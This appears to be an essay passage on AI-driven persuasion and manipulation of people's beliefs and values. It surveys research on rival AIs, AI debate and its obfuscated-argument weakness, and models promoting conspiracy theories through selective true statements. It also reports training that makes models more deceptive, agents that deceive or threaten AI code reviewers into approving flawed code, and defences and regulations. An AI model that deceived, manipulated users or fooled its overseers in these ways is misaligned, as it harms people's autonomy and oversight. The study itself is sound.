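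Suppose that 60 in every 100 patients need X, and neither AI tells the doctor which ones. She prescribes X to everyone and averages 6 points, while X's AI averages 18 and Y's AI averages 6. If Y's AI reveals what each patient needs, the doctor averages 10, Y's AI 14.8 and X's AI 17.2. X's AI does slightly worse but can't prevent this. The AIs' combined score rises whenever the doctor's does, so at least one of them gains by correcting her avoidable mistakes.

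The condition fails if the AIs have the same bias. Suppose the alternative to drug X is exercise, which nobody sells, instead of drug Y, and the second AI belongs to a pharmacy chain that profits from drug X as much as its maker does. When a patient needs exercise, both AIs get 12 points if the doctor prescribes the drug and 10 if she prescribes exercise, so every weighted average of their scores also favours the drug. Each AI averages 18 points per patient if both keep quiet and 17.2 if either tells her the truth, so they keep quiet. She prescribes the drug to everyone and is wrong about 40 patients in 100. Ten more AIs with the same bias wouldn't help her, but one that belonged to a chain of gyms and gained 12 points from exercise would.

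The basic theorem also assumes that the user knows how each AI tends to behave and responds in the best possible way, and that an aligned AI could have led her to the best action. Collina and colleagues dropped the last assumption for a user who tries all the AIs and relies on the best one. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) similarly concluded that a listener who picks one of several persuaders gets the full benefit of their information if the persuaders are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences.

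Collina and colleagues also tested whether suitable weights tend to exist. They had one language model judge 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person would, and made 100 imperfect copies of it by rewording its instructions. The best weighted mixture of the copies had about 52 per cent less error than the best single copy. In predicting real people's film ratings, the best mixture had more than 70 per cent less error than the best single AI, but a simple average did worse than that AI, so giving every adviser equal weight is not a safe rule.

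Ana's three groups disagree about the poultry shed, so they may well correct one another's claims about it. But all three want more of her time and money, and want her to recommend them to her friends. None of them gains if she ignores politics for a month and marks her pupils' essays. Like the two AIs that both profit from drug X, they have little reason to correct one another about how much attention politics deserves.

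A deeper problem is that the theorem treats the user's scores as fixed. It assumes the AIs can change what the doctor believes about her patients but not how much she cares about curing them. In Dai's attack, the AIs try to change the scores. If Ana's values shift until they match the growth party's, the party's AI becomes perfectly aligned with her, which would count as a success under the theorem.

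### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, proposed deliberately setting AIs against each other so that people could supervise AIs more capable than themselves. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making statements, and a human judge decides which won. Training rewards each AI only for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, both AIs do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

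Early experiments used human debaters. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates on physics puzzles with surprising answers, which drew attention to a problem researchers call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a mistake, and the opponent can only guess where it is. The judge then hears a confident argument answered by a vague complaint. The growth party's argument about wealth, with its hidden mistake, could work this way.

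Later experiments mostly asked judges about a long story that only the debaters had read. Debates of one or two turns didn't help the judges much. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported better results from longer debates between skilled people. According to the review in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate stopped helping in that study when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. The review also found that debate has no clear advantage over asking a weak AI judge to answer alone when the judge can see everything the debaters see. In one experiment, training the debaters raised judges' accuracy by about 4 per cent.

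*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports one of the few experiments in which a person hears both sides before deciding, and its results are more encouraging for human judges. People answered 41 per cent of questions correctly before a debate and 58 per cent afterwards, which still left about two in five answers wrong. Those who began with little confidence gained the most, and those who finished with high confidence were more often right. People also seemed to improve on related topics, but this could easily have been chance. Weaker AI models made no comparable gains in most settings, and in some they became less accurate.

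Debate is also less reliable when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Engels and colleagues of four games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success became less likely in all four games as the stronger AI improved.

Two AIs may be more useful to a judge when they cooperate than when they compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AIs work out together exactly where they disagreed, examine the evidence on each point, and either agree or identify the point on which everything else depended. AI judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after this process, compared with 49.2 per cent after an ordinary debate. A developer can tell two AIs to cooperate,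 but the religious movement and the growth party have little reason to give theirs that instruction.

A debate can mislead even when it ends with the right answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters who report only accurate evidence can still choose how to frame it, and that this framing may affect the judge's later decisions. Ana might correctly conclude from a debate that each hen has floor space the size of a sheet of paper, but also adopt one side's way of thinking about whether that matters.

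### Whether the truth has an advantage

Debate can work only if there is a truth advantage, meaning that a true claim is more persuasive than a false one when both are argued with equal skill. This is the truth factor in the economists' model of persuasion contests. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured this advantage with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, before and after talking with an AI that argued either for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

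| AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change in belief when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In every row except the third, the AIs were allowed to lie, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Claude was more persuasive when promoting conspiracy theories, and Gemini when debunking them. With GPT-4o, people who heard the case for a theory thought the AI had given them more new information and stronger arguments. Debunking produced large changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

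Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds, but made no clear difference to its success at debunking them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which it did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. When it did comply, it was still only 64 per cent as effective as the standard model. When GPT-5.2 was instructed to promote a theory, it usually argued against it, even without being told to use only accurate arguments, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

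But an accurate AI could still mislead people. In the first three experiments, even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points. Costello and colleagues attributed this to true but selective statements, such as suggestive facts without their context. A rival that checked each statement would find little to correct.

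After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers also told people that it had misled them and had an AI rebut its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant was 49 per cent sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99 per cent sure after talking with standard GPT-4o, and 10 per cent sure after the correction. Correcting the false claims of an AI that had argued against a theory did not undo its effect, so people weren't simply believing whichever AI spoke last.

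The contest was unequal, however, because the researchers had identified the first AI as the one that misled people, and it had no chance to reply. In Ana's case, each group's AI can accuse the others of lying, and she has no researcher to tell her which accusation is true.

The truth had a much clearer advantage in what people were willing to share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of participants who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After it argued for a theory, the share who would post in favour rose by at most 8.8 points with any model, and even that could have been chance. Costello and colleagues suggested that people are more careful about spreading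 claims that may turn out to be false because doing so could damage their reputation.

If so, false claims may spread less than their effect on private belief suggests, which would help the honest side when rival AIs compete. People may hold back less when repeating moral views. Ana would be embarrassed to repeat a false story about a farm, but she has less to fear from repeating a moral view her friends hold, and may even gain status by it.

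### Training AIs to win an audience

Competition can also make AIs less honest. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small language models to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media. A model wrote two messages about the same real product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people, each with a biography and played by another AI, commented on the messages and chose one. The model then learned from the message that won. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the comments.

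El and Zou reported that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The figures for sales and votes combine results from different training runs, and the increases in deception, disinformation and populist rhetoric are relative to low starting rates. The table gives matching results from the second version of the training. The gain is the amount by which the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50 per cent.

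| Task and model | Gain (points) | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten cases El and Zou examined, even though they had told the models to be truthful. The exception was Llama on social media. Some of the falsehoods were small. One model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article said at least 78, and another described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Real people, like the simulated audiences, tended to prefer the trained model's sales messages, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons.

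The audience in this experiment saw the rivals' two messages side by side, and neither rival could reply to point out a falsehood in the other's message. Debate also rewards AIs for winning over an audience, but it lets each one reply. Competition is therefore more likely to encourage honesty in a courtroom, where both sides address the same jury, than in advertising or on social media, where rivals mostly don't respond to each other.

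### Where correction fails

Even when rivals can reply, one may have a much better AI. In the economists' contests, a large enough advantage in AI outweighs the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues warned that access to the most capable AI could let a campaign beat rivals that have a stronger case. In their experiments, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a human, depending on the kind of human persuader.

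Corrections also have to reach the people who heard the original claim. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points and the correction lowered it by 19.2. At those rates, the correction would have to reach about 71 per cent of the people misled to return average belief to where it started. Few corrections outside a laboratory reach that many, especially when the original message was a private conversation that no rival saw. The growth party, for example, can't answer what the religious movement's AI tells Ana privately in the name of a friend.

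Ana also has limited time. Thordal-Le Quement modelled a listener who consults experts one at a time without knowing which are biased, where each consultation takes time or money. A biased expert has a reason to imitate an unbiased one so that the listener stops asking. As a result, the listener can be worse off with more experts, with more trustworthy experts, or when each consultation takes less time or money. The party's free assistant could do this by giving Ana a summary so balanced in tone that she sees no need for a second opinion.

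*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that when publishing verifiable evidence costs money, adding persuaders can leave the listener knowing less, because each may publish less when others are publishing too. For example, two animal charities might each leave an expensive farm inspection to the other. The opposite can happen when hiding or falsifying information costs money, because one persuader's honesty then encourages the others to be more honest.

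Rivals can still help with moral questions. Ana has no list of the objections a speaker might be hiding, but the growth party has a strong incentive to look for objections to the animal-protection group's argument about hens and dogs. If its AI searches for months and finds only weak ones, that is some evidence that the argument is sound. The groups' AIs can also point out one another's contradictions and tell Ana about considerations the others left out.

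But bad objections can persuade Ana too, as Dai pointed out about counterarguments. She also can't check how much a hen's pain matters the way she could check the shed. The debate experiments used questions with known answers, and only that made it possible to measure whether judges improved. If Ana's three persuaders are equally skilled, their efforts may cancel out and leave her values roughly where they started. That would keep any one group from capturing her, but it would not bring her closer to what she would conclude after idealised deliberation, because none of the three is arguing for that.

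## Defences and what they cost

Ana can't rely on rival persuaders alone to protect her. She and her adviser could use some of the proposed defences themselves. Others are rules for the people who write to her, or for the companies that build their AIs. Nearly all of these defences also get in the way of honest people she could learn from.

### Isolation

Ana could stop reading anything from outside a small circle of people and AIs that she trusts, so that nobody would have to tell manipulation from useful information. The main drawback, given in Dai's fifth premise, is that she would lose contact with people whose experiences differ from hers.

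If many people did this, society would suffer too. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that people who fear a rival's AI will try to ensure that they and their children see only material that agrees with their ideology. Ideologies that spread aggressively and hold on to their members would gain ground. In the worst cases, the result would be stable authoritarian rule or closed ideological groups that can't cooperate. Even a thoughtful group that found, for example, a much better argument about how to treat animals would struggle to share it, because outsiders would be afraid to listen.

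Isolation also doesn't protect people from manipulation by the sources they still listen to. The same essay suggests that short conversations with strangers may have little effect, because humans evolved among people who tried to manipulate them and should have developed some resistance. AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months are a more plausible danger. If Ana ignores strangers but keeps using the growth party's free assistant, she is still exposed to the stronger influence.

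### Filters that predict what friends would say

Dai considered a filter that lets friends' messages through as long as they still sound like the friend. Ana's adviser would keep a model of what each friend might naturally say and flag anything unlikely as a sign that an AI had manipulated the friend or was writing in the friend's name.

Suppose Ana's friends send her 1,000 messages a year, and 20 of them come from friends whom an AI has manipulated. The filter flags 80 per cent of these (16 messages) and 5 per cent of the 980 honest ones (49 messages), so about three-quarters of the flagged messages are honest. The filter flags these honest messages because they say something unexpected, which also makes them the most likely to teach Ana something. An attacker who understands the filter can keep every message within the expected range, so the filter will probably catch fewer attacks over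 time.

The filter would also have to predict when honest people will change their minds. Suppose that Ben, an old friend of Ana's who has always eaten meat, decides over the winter that hens matter a great deal. Before he writes to her, his own AI might warn him that the message will make her adviser suspicious and more likely to block him. Dai imagined a similar warning, in which the AI finally asks the sender whether he is sure. Ben may decide to write about football instead. Dai concluded that moral progress would then depend more on which views the filters predict and let through than on what people think.

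Bad filters would also be hard to repair. People would have to discuss what a sincere change of mind looks like, and each could suspect the others of trying to weaken the filters as part of an attack. Dai feared that poor early models could make the failure permanent.

Christiano preferred that the adviser judge a message by its likely effects rather than by whether someone had compromised the sender. Ben's message would then get through if his argument was good. But the adviser would have to know which effects were good, and it may not know that for moral arguments. Christiano expected filtering to be only a minor part of the defence.

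### Deposits, liability and control over attention

Christiano also expected people to guard their attention much more closely once AIs produce far more messages than anyone could read. Attackers usually can't force Ana to look at something. Christiano compared guarding attention to the way modern societies protect people from bullets. People who deal with a physical system want somebody to be liable for what it does, and enough monitoring to enforce that liability. Similarly, anyone who wanted Ana to read a message would accept legal liability for harming her or put down a deposit.

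Deposits can deter attacks even if Ana's side doesn't catch every one, or catch it quickly. If a manipulative message is worth £3 to the attacker, and one in ten is eventually discovered and costs the attacker the deposit, any deposit above £30 makes the attack unprofitable on average.

Honest people have to put down deposits too. Suppose that writing to Ana is worth 60p to Ben, and that he has a 1 per cent chance of losing his deposit by mistake. He will write only if the deposit is below £60. In general, a deposit stops attackers without stopping honest people if:

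attacker's gain / chance of catching the attacker < deposit < honest sender's gain / chance of punishing the honest sender

With these numbers, any deposit between £30 and £60 deters the attacker without deterring Ben. But if the chance of a mistake rises to 5 per cent, Ben will write only if the deposit is below £12, so any deposit that deters the attacker also deters Ben. Deposits can work even when detection is slow and patchy, but someone still has to tell Ben from the attacker.

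Harm is harder to judge when the attacker changes Ana's values. Christiano wanted senders to be liable for what the listener would judge harmful on reflection. If the growth party's campaign has worked, Ana is happy with her new views and gives the deposit back. Anyone judging on her behalf would have no agreed standard to use. Deposits are better suited to fraud and false reports, where the harm eventually becomes visible.

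*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) analyses a related device, the guarantee. A customer has reason to distrust a shopkeeper who might recommend a product whatever its quality. With a guarantee, the shopkeeper loses money by recommending a bad one. If the adviser makes the first promise, the two together are sure to do at least as well as they would with the best fixed choice made without advice, but they may be unable to reach the best possible outcome. If the listener goes first, the best outcome is always possible, but the two may do worse than they would have without any promises. Guarantees are easiest to apply to something like a kettle, which visibly breaks. They are harder to apply to moral views, which may be mistaken without ever failing in a way that both sides can see.

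Christiano accepted that some people would protect themselves less well than others, just as some computer systems are less secure than others. The people who were easiest to manipulate would in effect lose their influence over the future for a while. Christiano expected many of them to regain it later, for example through states that still cared about their welfare.

### Warnings and personal AI advisers

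An adviser could also leave the decision to Ana and tell her what a message is meant to do. Christiano imagined that automated systems would look at most messages first and report their intended effect. Even accurate labels are useful only if people respond to them.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested warnings in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Each person talked with an AI that was trying to change their mind, about housing policy in the first experiment and about one of fifteen political questions in the second. Some first read a short warning that AIs can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue. Without a warning, people moved about 8.4 points towards the AI's position, and warnings reduced that movement by 48 per cent.

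In the second experiment, another group also learned which position the AI would argue for. This is close to the label that Christiano described, but it did not work detectably better than the general warning. People seem to have benefited from remembering that the AI might be partisan, and to have gained little more from knowing its aim. This helps Ana in one way, because an adviser can give a general warning without having to detect anything.

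The experiments don't show whether the warning made people more discerning or only harder to persuade. The AI argued about issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so resisting it was not clearly right or wrong. Orchinik and Rand found no clear fall in people's trust in generative AI, which suggests the warning didn't make them suspicious of everything. But they noted that researchers still have to test whether the warning also weakens beneficial persuasion. If it does, a warning on every message would halve the effect of Ben's good argument as well as everyone else's.

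Warnings may also become less effective with repetition. In the earlier example of monthly conversations, Ana's total shift levelled off near 16.7 points. A warning that halved the effect of every conversation would reduce that to about 8.3, but only if she took the tenth warning as seriously as the first. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites 2016 work by Bonnie Anderson and colleagues on why people's brains get used to security warnings.

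Late warnings are even weaker. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,012 people chose books, some with help from an AI that steered them towards sponsored titles. Few noticed the steering. When the researchers explained it afterwards, the share of people who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Participants found this explanation more informative than the labels they had seen while choosing. The choice of a book is minor, and people may have kept theirs because they liked it, but Ana could also like the values that someone had steered her towards.

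*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested an AI agent that defends people against manipulative tactics in chats. It measured separately whether people noticed the tactics and whether they complied, because even someone who notices manipulation may go along with it.

Ana's adviser is also open to persuasion. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), AI agents asked other AI agents to approve requests that broke the rules. In one case, an agent submitted code with a security flaw to a reviewer that had a written policy and test results to check it against. The researchers told some agents to persuade, deceive or threaten the reviewer. Across three settings like this one, instructions to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, instructions to persuade by 19, and instructions to threaten by 6. Part of the increase may have come from extra attempts, because these agents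 could keep arguing after a refusal, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision.

The reviewers gave in even with written rules to apply. Ana's adviser has no written rules for deciding whether a moral argument is manipulative, so it is probably easier to persuade. It could refuse to discuss its decisions with senders, which would deny them extra chances to persuade it. But then Ben couldn't explain that he had simply changed his mind.

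### Committing in advance to a rule

Ana could make misleading her unprofitable by announcing in advance how she will respond to advice, instead of judging each message. *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games* (Barton, 2026) gives an example in which a seller knows which product suits a buyer but cares only about profit.

Suppose the seller makes £40 on a plain laptop and £100 on an expensive one. Left alone, the seller recommends the expensive one to everybody. So the buyer announces that she will buy what the seller recommends only if the seller first publicly destroys an amount of money equal to the profit on that sale. The seller must now destroy £40 to sell the plain laptop and £100 to sell the expensive one, so it makes no profit either way and no longer has a reason to mislead her.

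The seller has no reason to be honest either. Recommending the right laptop is one of the seller's best strategies, but so is recommending the same laptop to everybody. So the buyer may get the full benefit of good advice, none of it, or anything in between.

Barton's main point is that the arrangement fails if the buyer is even slightly unsure of the seller's profits. If the expensive laptop really brings in £101, the seller who burns £100 keeps £1, and so recommends it to everybody again. Barton proved that this happens quite generally when a speaker's preferences are private and don't depend on the truth. Honest advice is sometimes still possible if the truth matters to the seller or the buyer has some evidence of her own. Ana's main obstacle is that she would need to know exactly how much her conversion is worth to the religious movement, and the movement may not know this either.

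*Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) offers a different rule for a listener with several persuaders. She decides in advance how likely she will be to choose each option, given each belief she might end up with. If she sets these probabilities correctly, no persuader can do better than to reveal the truth.

The petition against cruel farms shows the idea with one persuader. The animal-protection group got Ana's signature against 60 farms in 100, though only 30 were cruel, because she signed whenever cruelty was at least 50 per cent likely. Suppose she promises instead to sign with a probability equal to her estimate. With the group's blurred inspections, she thinks each of the 60 farms is 50 per cent likely to be cruel, so she signs against about 30 of them. With perfect inspections, she signs against only the 30 cruel farms. The group gets about 30 signatures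 either way, so it gains nothing by blurring the evidence.

Again, the persuader gains nothing by being clear. If the inspections stay blurred, Ana tosses a coin for each suspicious farm and has to keep to the result even when she would rather not. With several persuaders too, the model ensures only that a truthful outcome is possible, and less informative outcomes may remain.

Both rules also depend on Ana still wanting to keep her promise when the time comes. A group that can change her values might persuade her that the promise was foolish. She could have her adviser enforce it against her later wishes, but that would be a mild form of value lock-in.

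### Separating deliberation from competition

Christiano's most ambitious proposal is to separate deliberation from competition. Deliberation means working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. It pushes people to adopt whatever views spread best and to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and as it speeds up, it may leave them no time to think.

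The two sides could agree to stop competing until they have finished thinking, but they would have to halt even economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano therefore suggested letting AIs compete on people's behalf. Ana's AI would earn money, protect her and keep up with its rivals. She could think at her own pace, perhaps for decades, without losing out, and then tell it how to use the influence it had gathered. This requires aligned AIs and something like the strategy-stealing assumption, under which an AI whose owner is still undecided can compete as well as one with a fixed goal.

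Decoupling would also remove a useful check, because a community that reasons badly about facts normally loses influence to communities that reason better. If its AI did all the competing, it would keep its share of influence and might eventually devote enormous resources to something that nobody would like. Christiano found this scary but still favoured decoupling on balance. Decoupling would also disadvantage some people, such as those with plenty of money for advertisements or with views that come across best in heated arguments, and they would have reason to resist it.

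The separation may not hold even between Ana and her own AI. As technology changes, the AI will meet situations that her instructions don't cover and will have to ask her what she wants. Some of these questions will be the ones she hoped to postpone. Rivals would then have a reason to influence her answers.

Christiano admitted a more basic limit: people both deliberate and compete when they talk to each other. Ana needs Ben's experience and arguments, but in the same conversation either of them can leave things out or play on the other's fears.

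One defence is for people to think separately, possibly for a very long time. They could still deal with each other, but they couldn't really learn from each other. Reuniting would be difficult because any of them might have decided in the meantime to manipulate the others, and those who hadn't could not easily show it. Christiano suggested that they might share detailed histories of their time apart, or each join new communities built for the purpose, whose origins everyone could trust.

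A trustworthy history would show how Ben came to his view, which his message alone cannot. But an AI able to manipulate Ana through years of ordinary-looking conversation could presumably also write a convincing false history. Christiano expected all this to be messy and doubted that people could ever fully separate deliberation from competition.

### Rules for developers and users

Developers can limit what their models do for anyone who wants to persuade Ana. The rule with the best evidence requires the model to be accurate, which made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Such a rule doesn't stop a model from choosing which true facts to mention, and it gives power to whoever decides what is accurate. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that even a careful effort to make AIs truthful could lock in today's biases and assumptions. That danger is greatest for moral claims, because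 nobody can look up the answer.

Models from different developers also differ in what they refuse to do, so an attacker can choose whichever is least strict. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for extremely harmful things, such as joining a terrorist group. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

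Google introduced a formal threshold for manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Before releasing such a model outside the company, Google must write a safety case and judge the remaining risk acceptable. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

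Two features of the framework limit how much it could help Ana. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, Google may consider that other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards, so one careless company can lower the standard for the rest. The required safeguards against misuse apply only to releases outside the company. For misuse by its own staff, Google relies on measures such as background checks and access restrictions. The framework therefore wouldn't stop an organisation from using its own model to persuade the public.

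Companies are at least testing for this risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) both include assessments of harmful manipulation, and Google's report also covers testing by outsiders. But the part of Google's report on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, but none on manipulation.

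OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework*, its plan for handling the most dangerous capabilities. It instead handles persuasion through the *Model Spec*, limits on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework concentrates on severe harms that would be sudden or impossible to undo. Even a slow change in people's values could become impossible to undo if people then locked the new values in.

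According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary. But the European Union has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025, under Article 5 of its AI Act. The ban applies to those who use a system as well as those who sell it, so a group that builds its own AI can break the law by using it in these ways. A group outside the EU can also break the law if people in the EU receive the output.

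The ban applies only to AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines from the same month exclude lawful persuasion, which they describe as transparent and respectful of people's autonomy.

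If Ana lived in the EU, the declared advocate would clearly be acting lawfully. An AI that posed as her friend for years would be at greater legal risk, because it deceives her about who is speaking. But a prosecutor would still have to show significant harm, and the law mainly covers physical, psychological and financial harm. It is not obvious that a change in how much Ana cares about hens would count as any of these.

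The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies before a model reaches the public. Developers who sign it agree to assess and reduce four large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation, from their most powerful models. The code is voluntary, and this part of it doesn't cover small models, though the experiments on political persuasion showed that they can be persuasive too.

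| Rule | Whom it binds | Would it reach a group that uses its own AI on outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's accuracy requirement | Users of that developer's models | No |
| Google's manipulation threshold | Google, when it releases a model | No |
| OpenAI's usage rules | Users of OpenAI's models | No |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI in the EU | Yes, if the techniques and the harm meet its conditions |
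| EU code of practice | Developers who sign it | Only if the group has signed and builds one of the most powerful models |

Only Article 5 applies to a group that trains a modest AI of its own. Ana's adviser sees only the messages, but a court could also see whether the group's AI had been choosing whatever moved her most, if it had the power to order the group to hand over its instructions and discarded drafts. Somebody would first have to suspect the group, though, and they would have little reason to after a year of true, well-argued messages.
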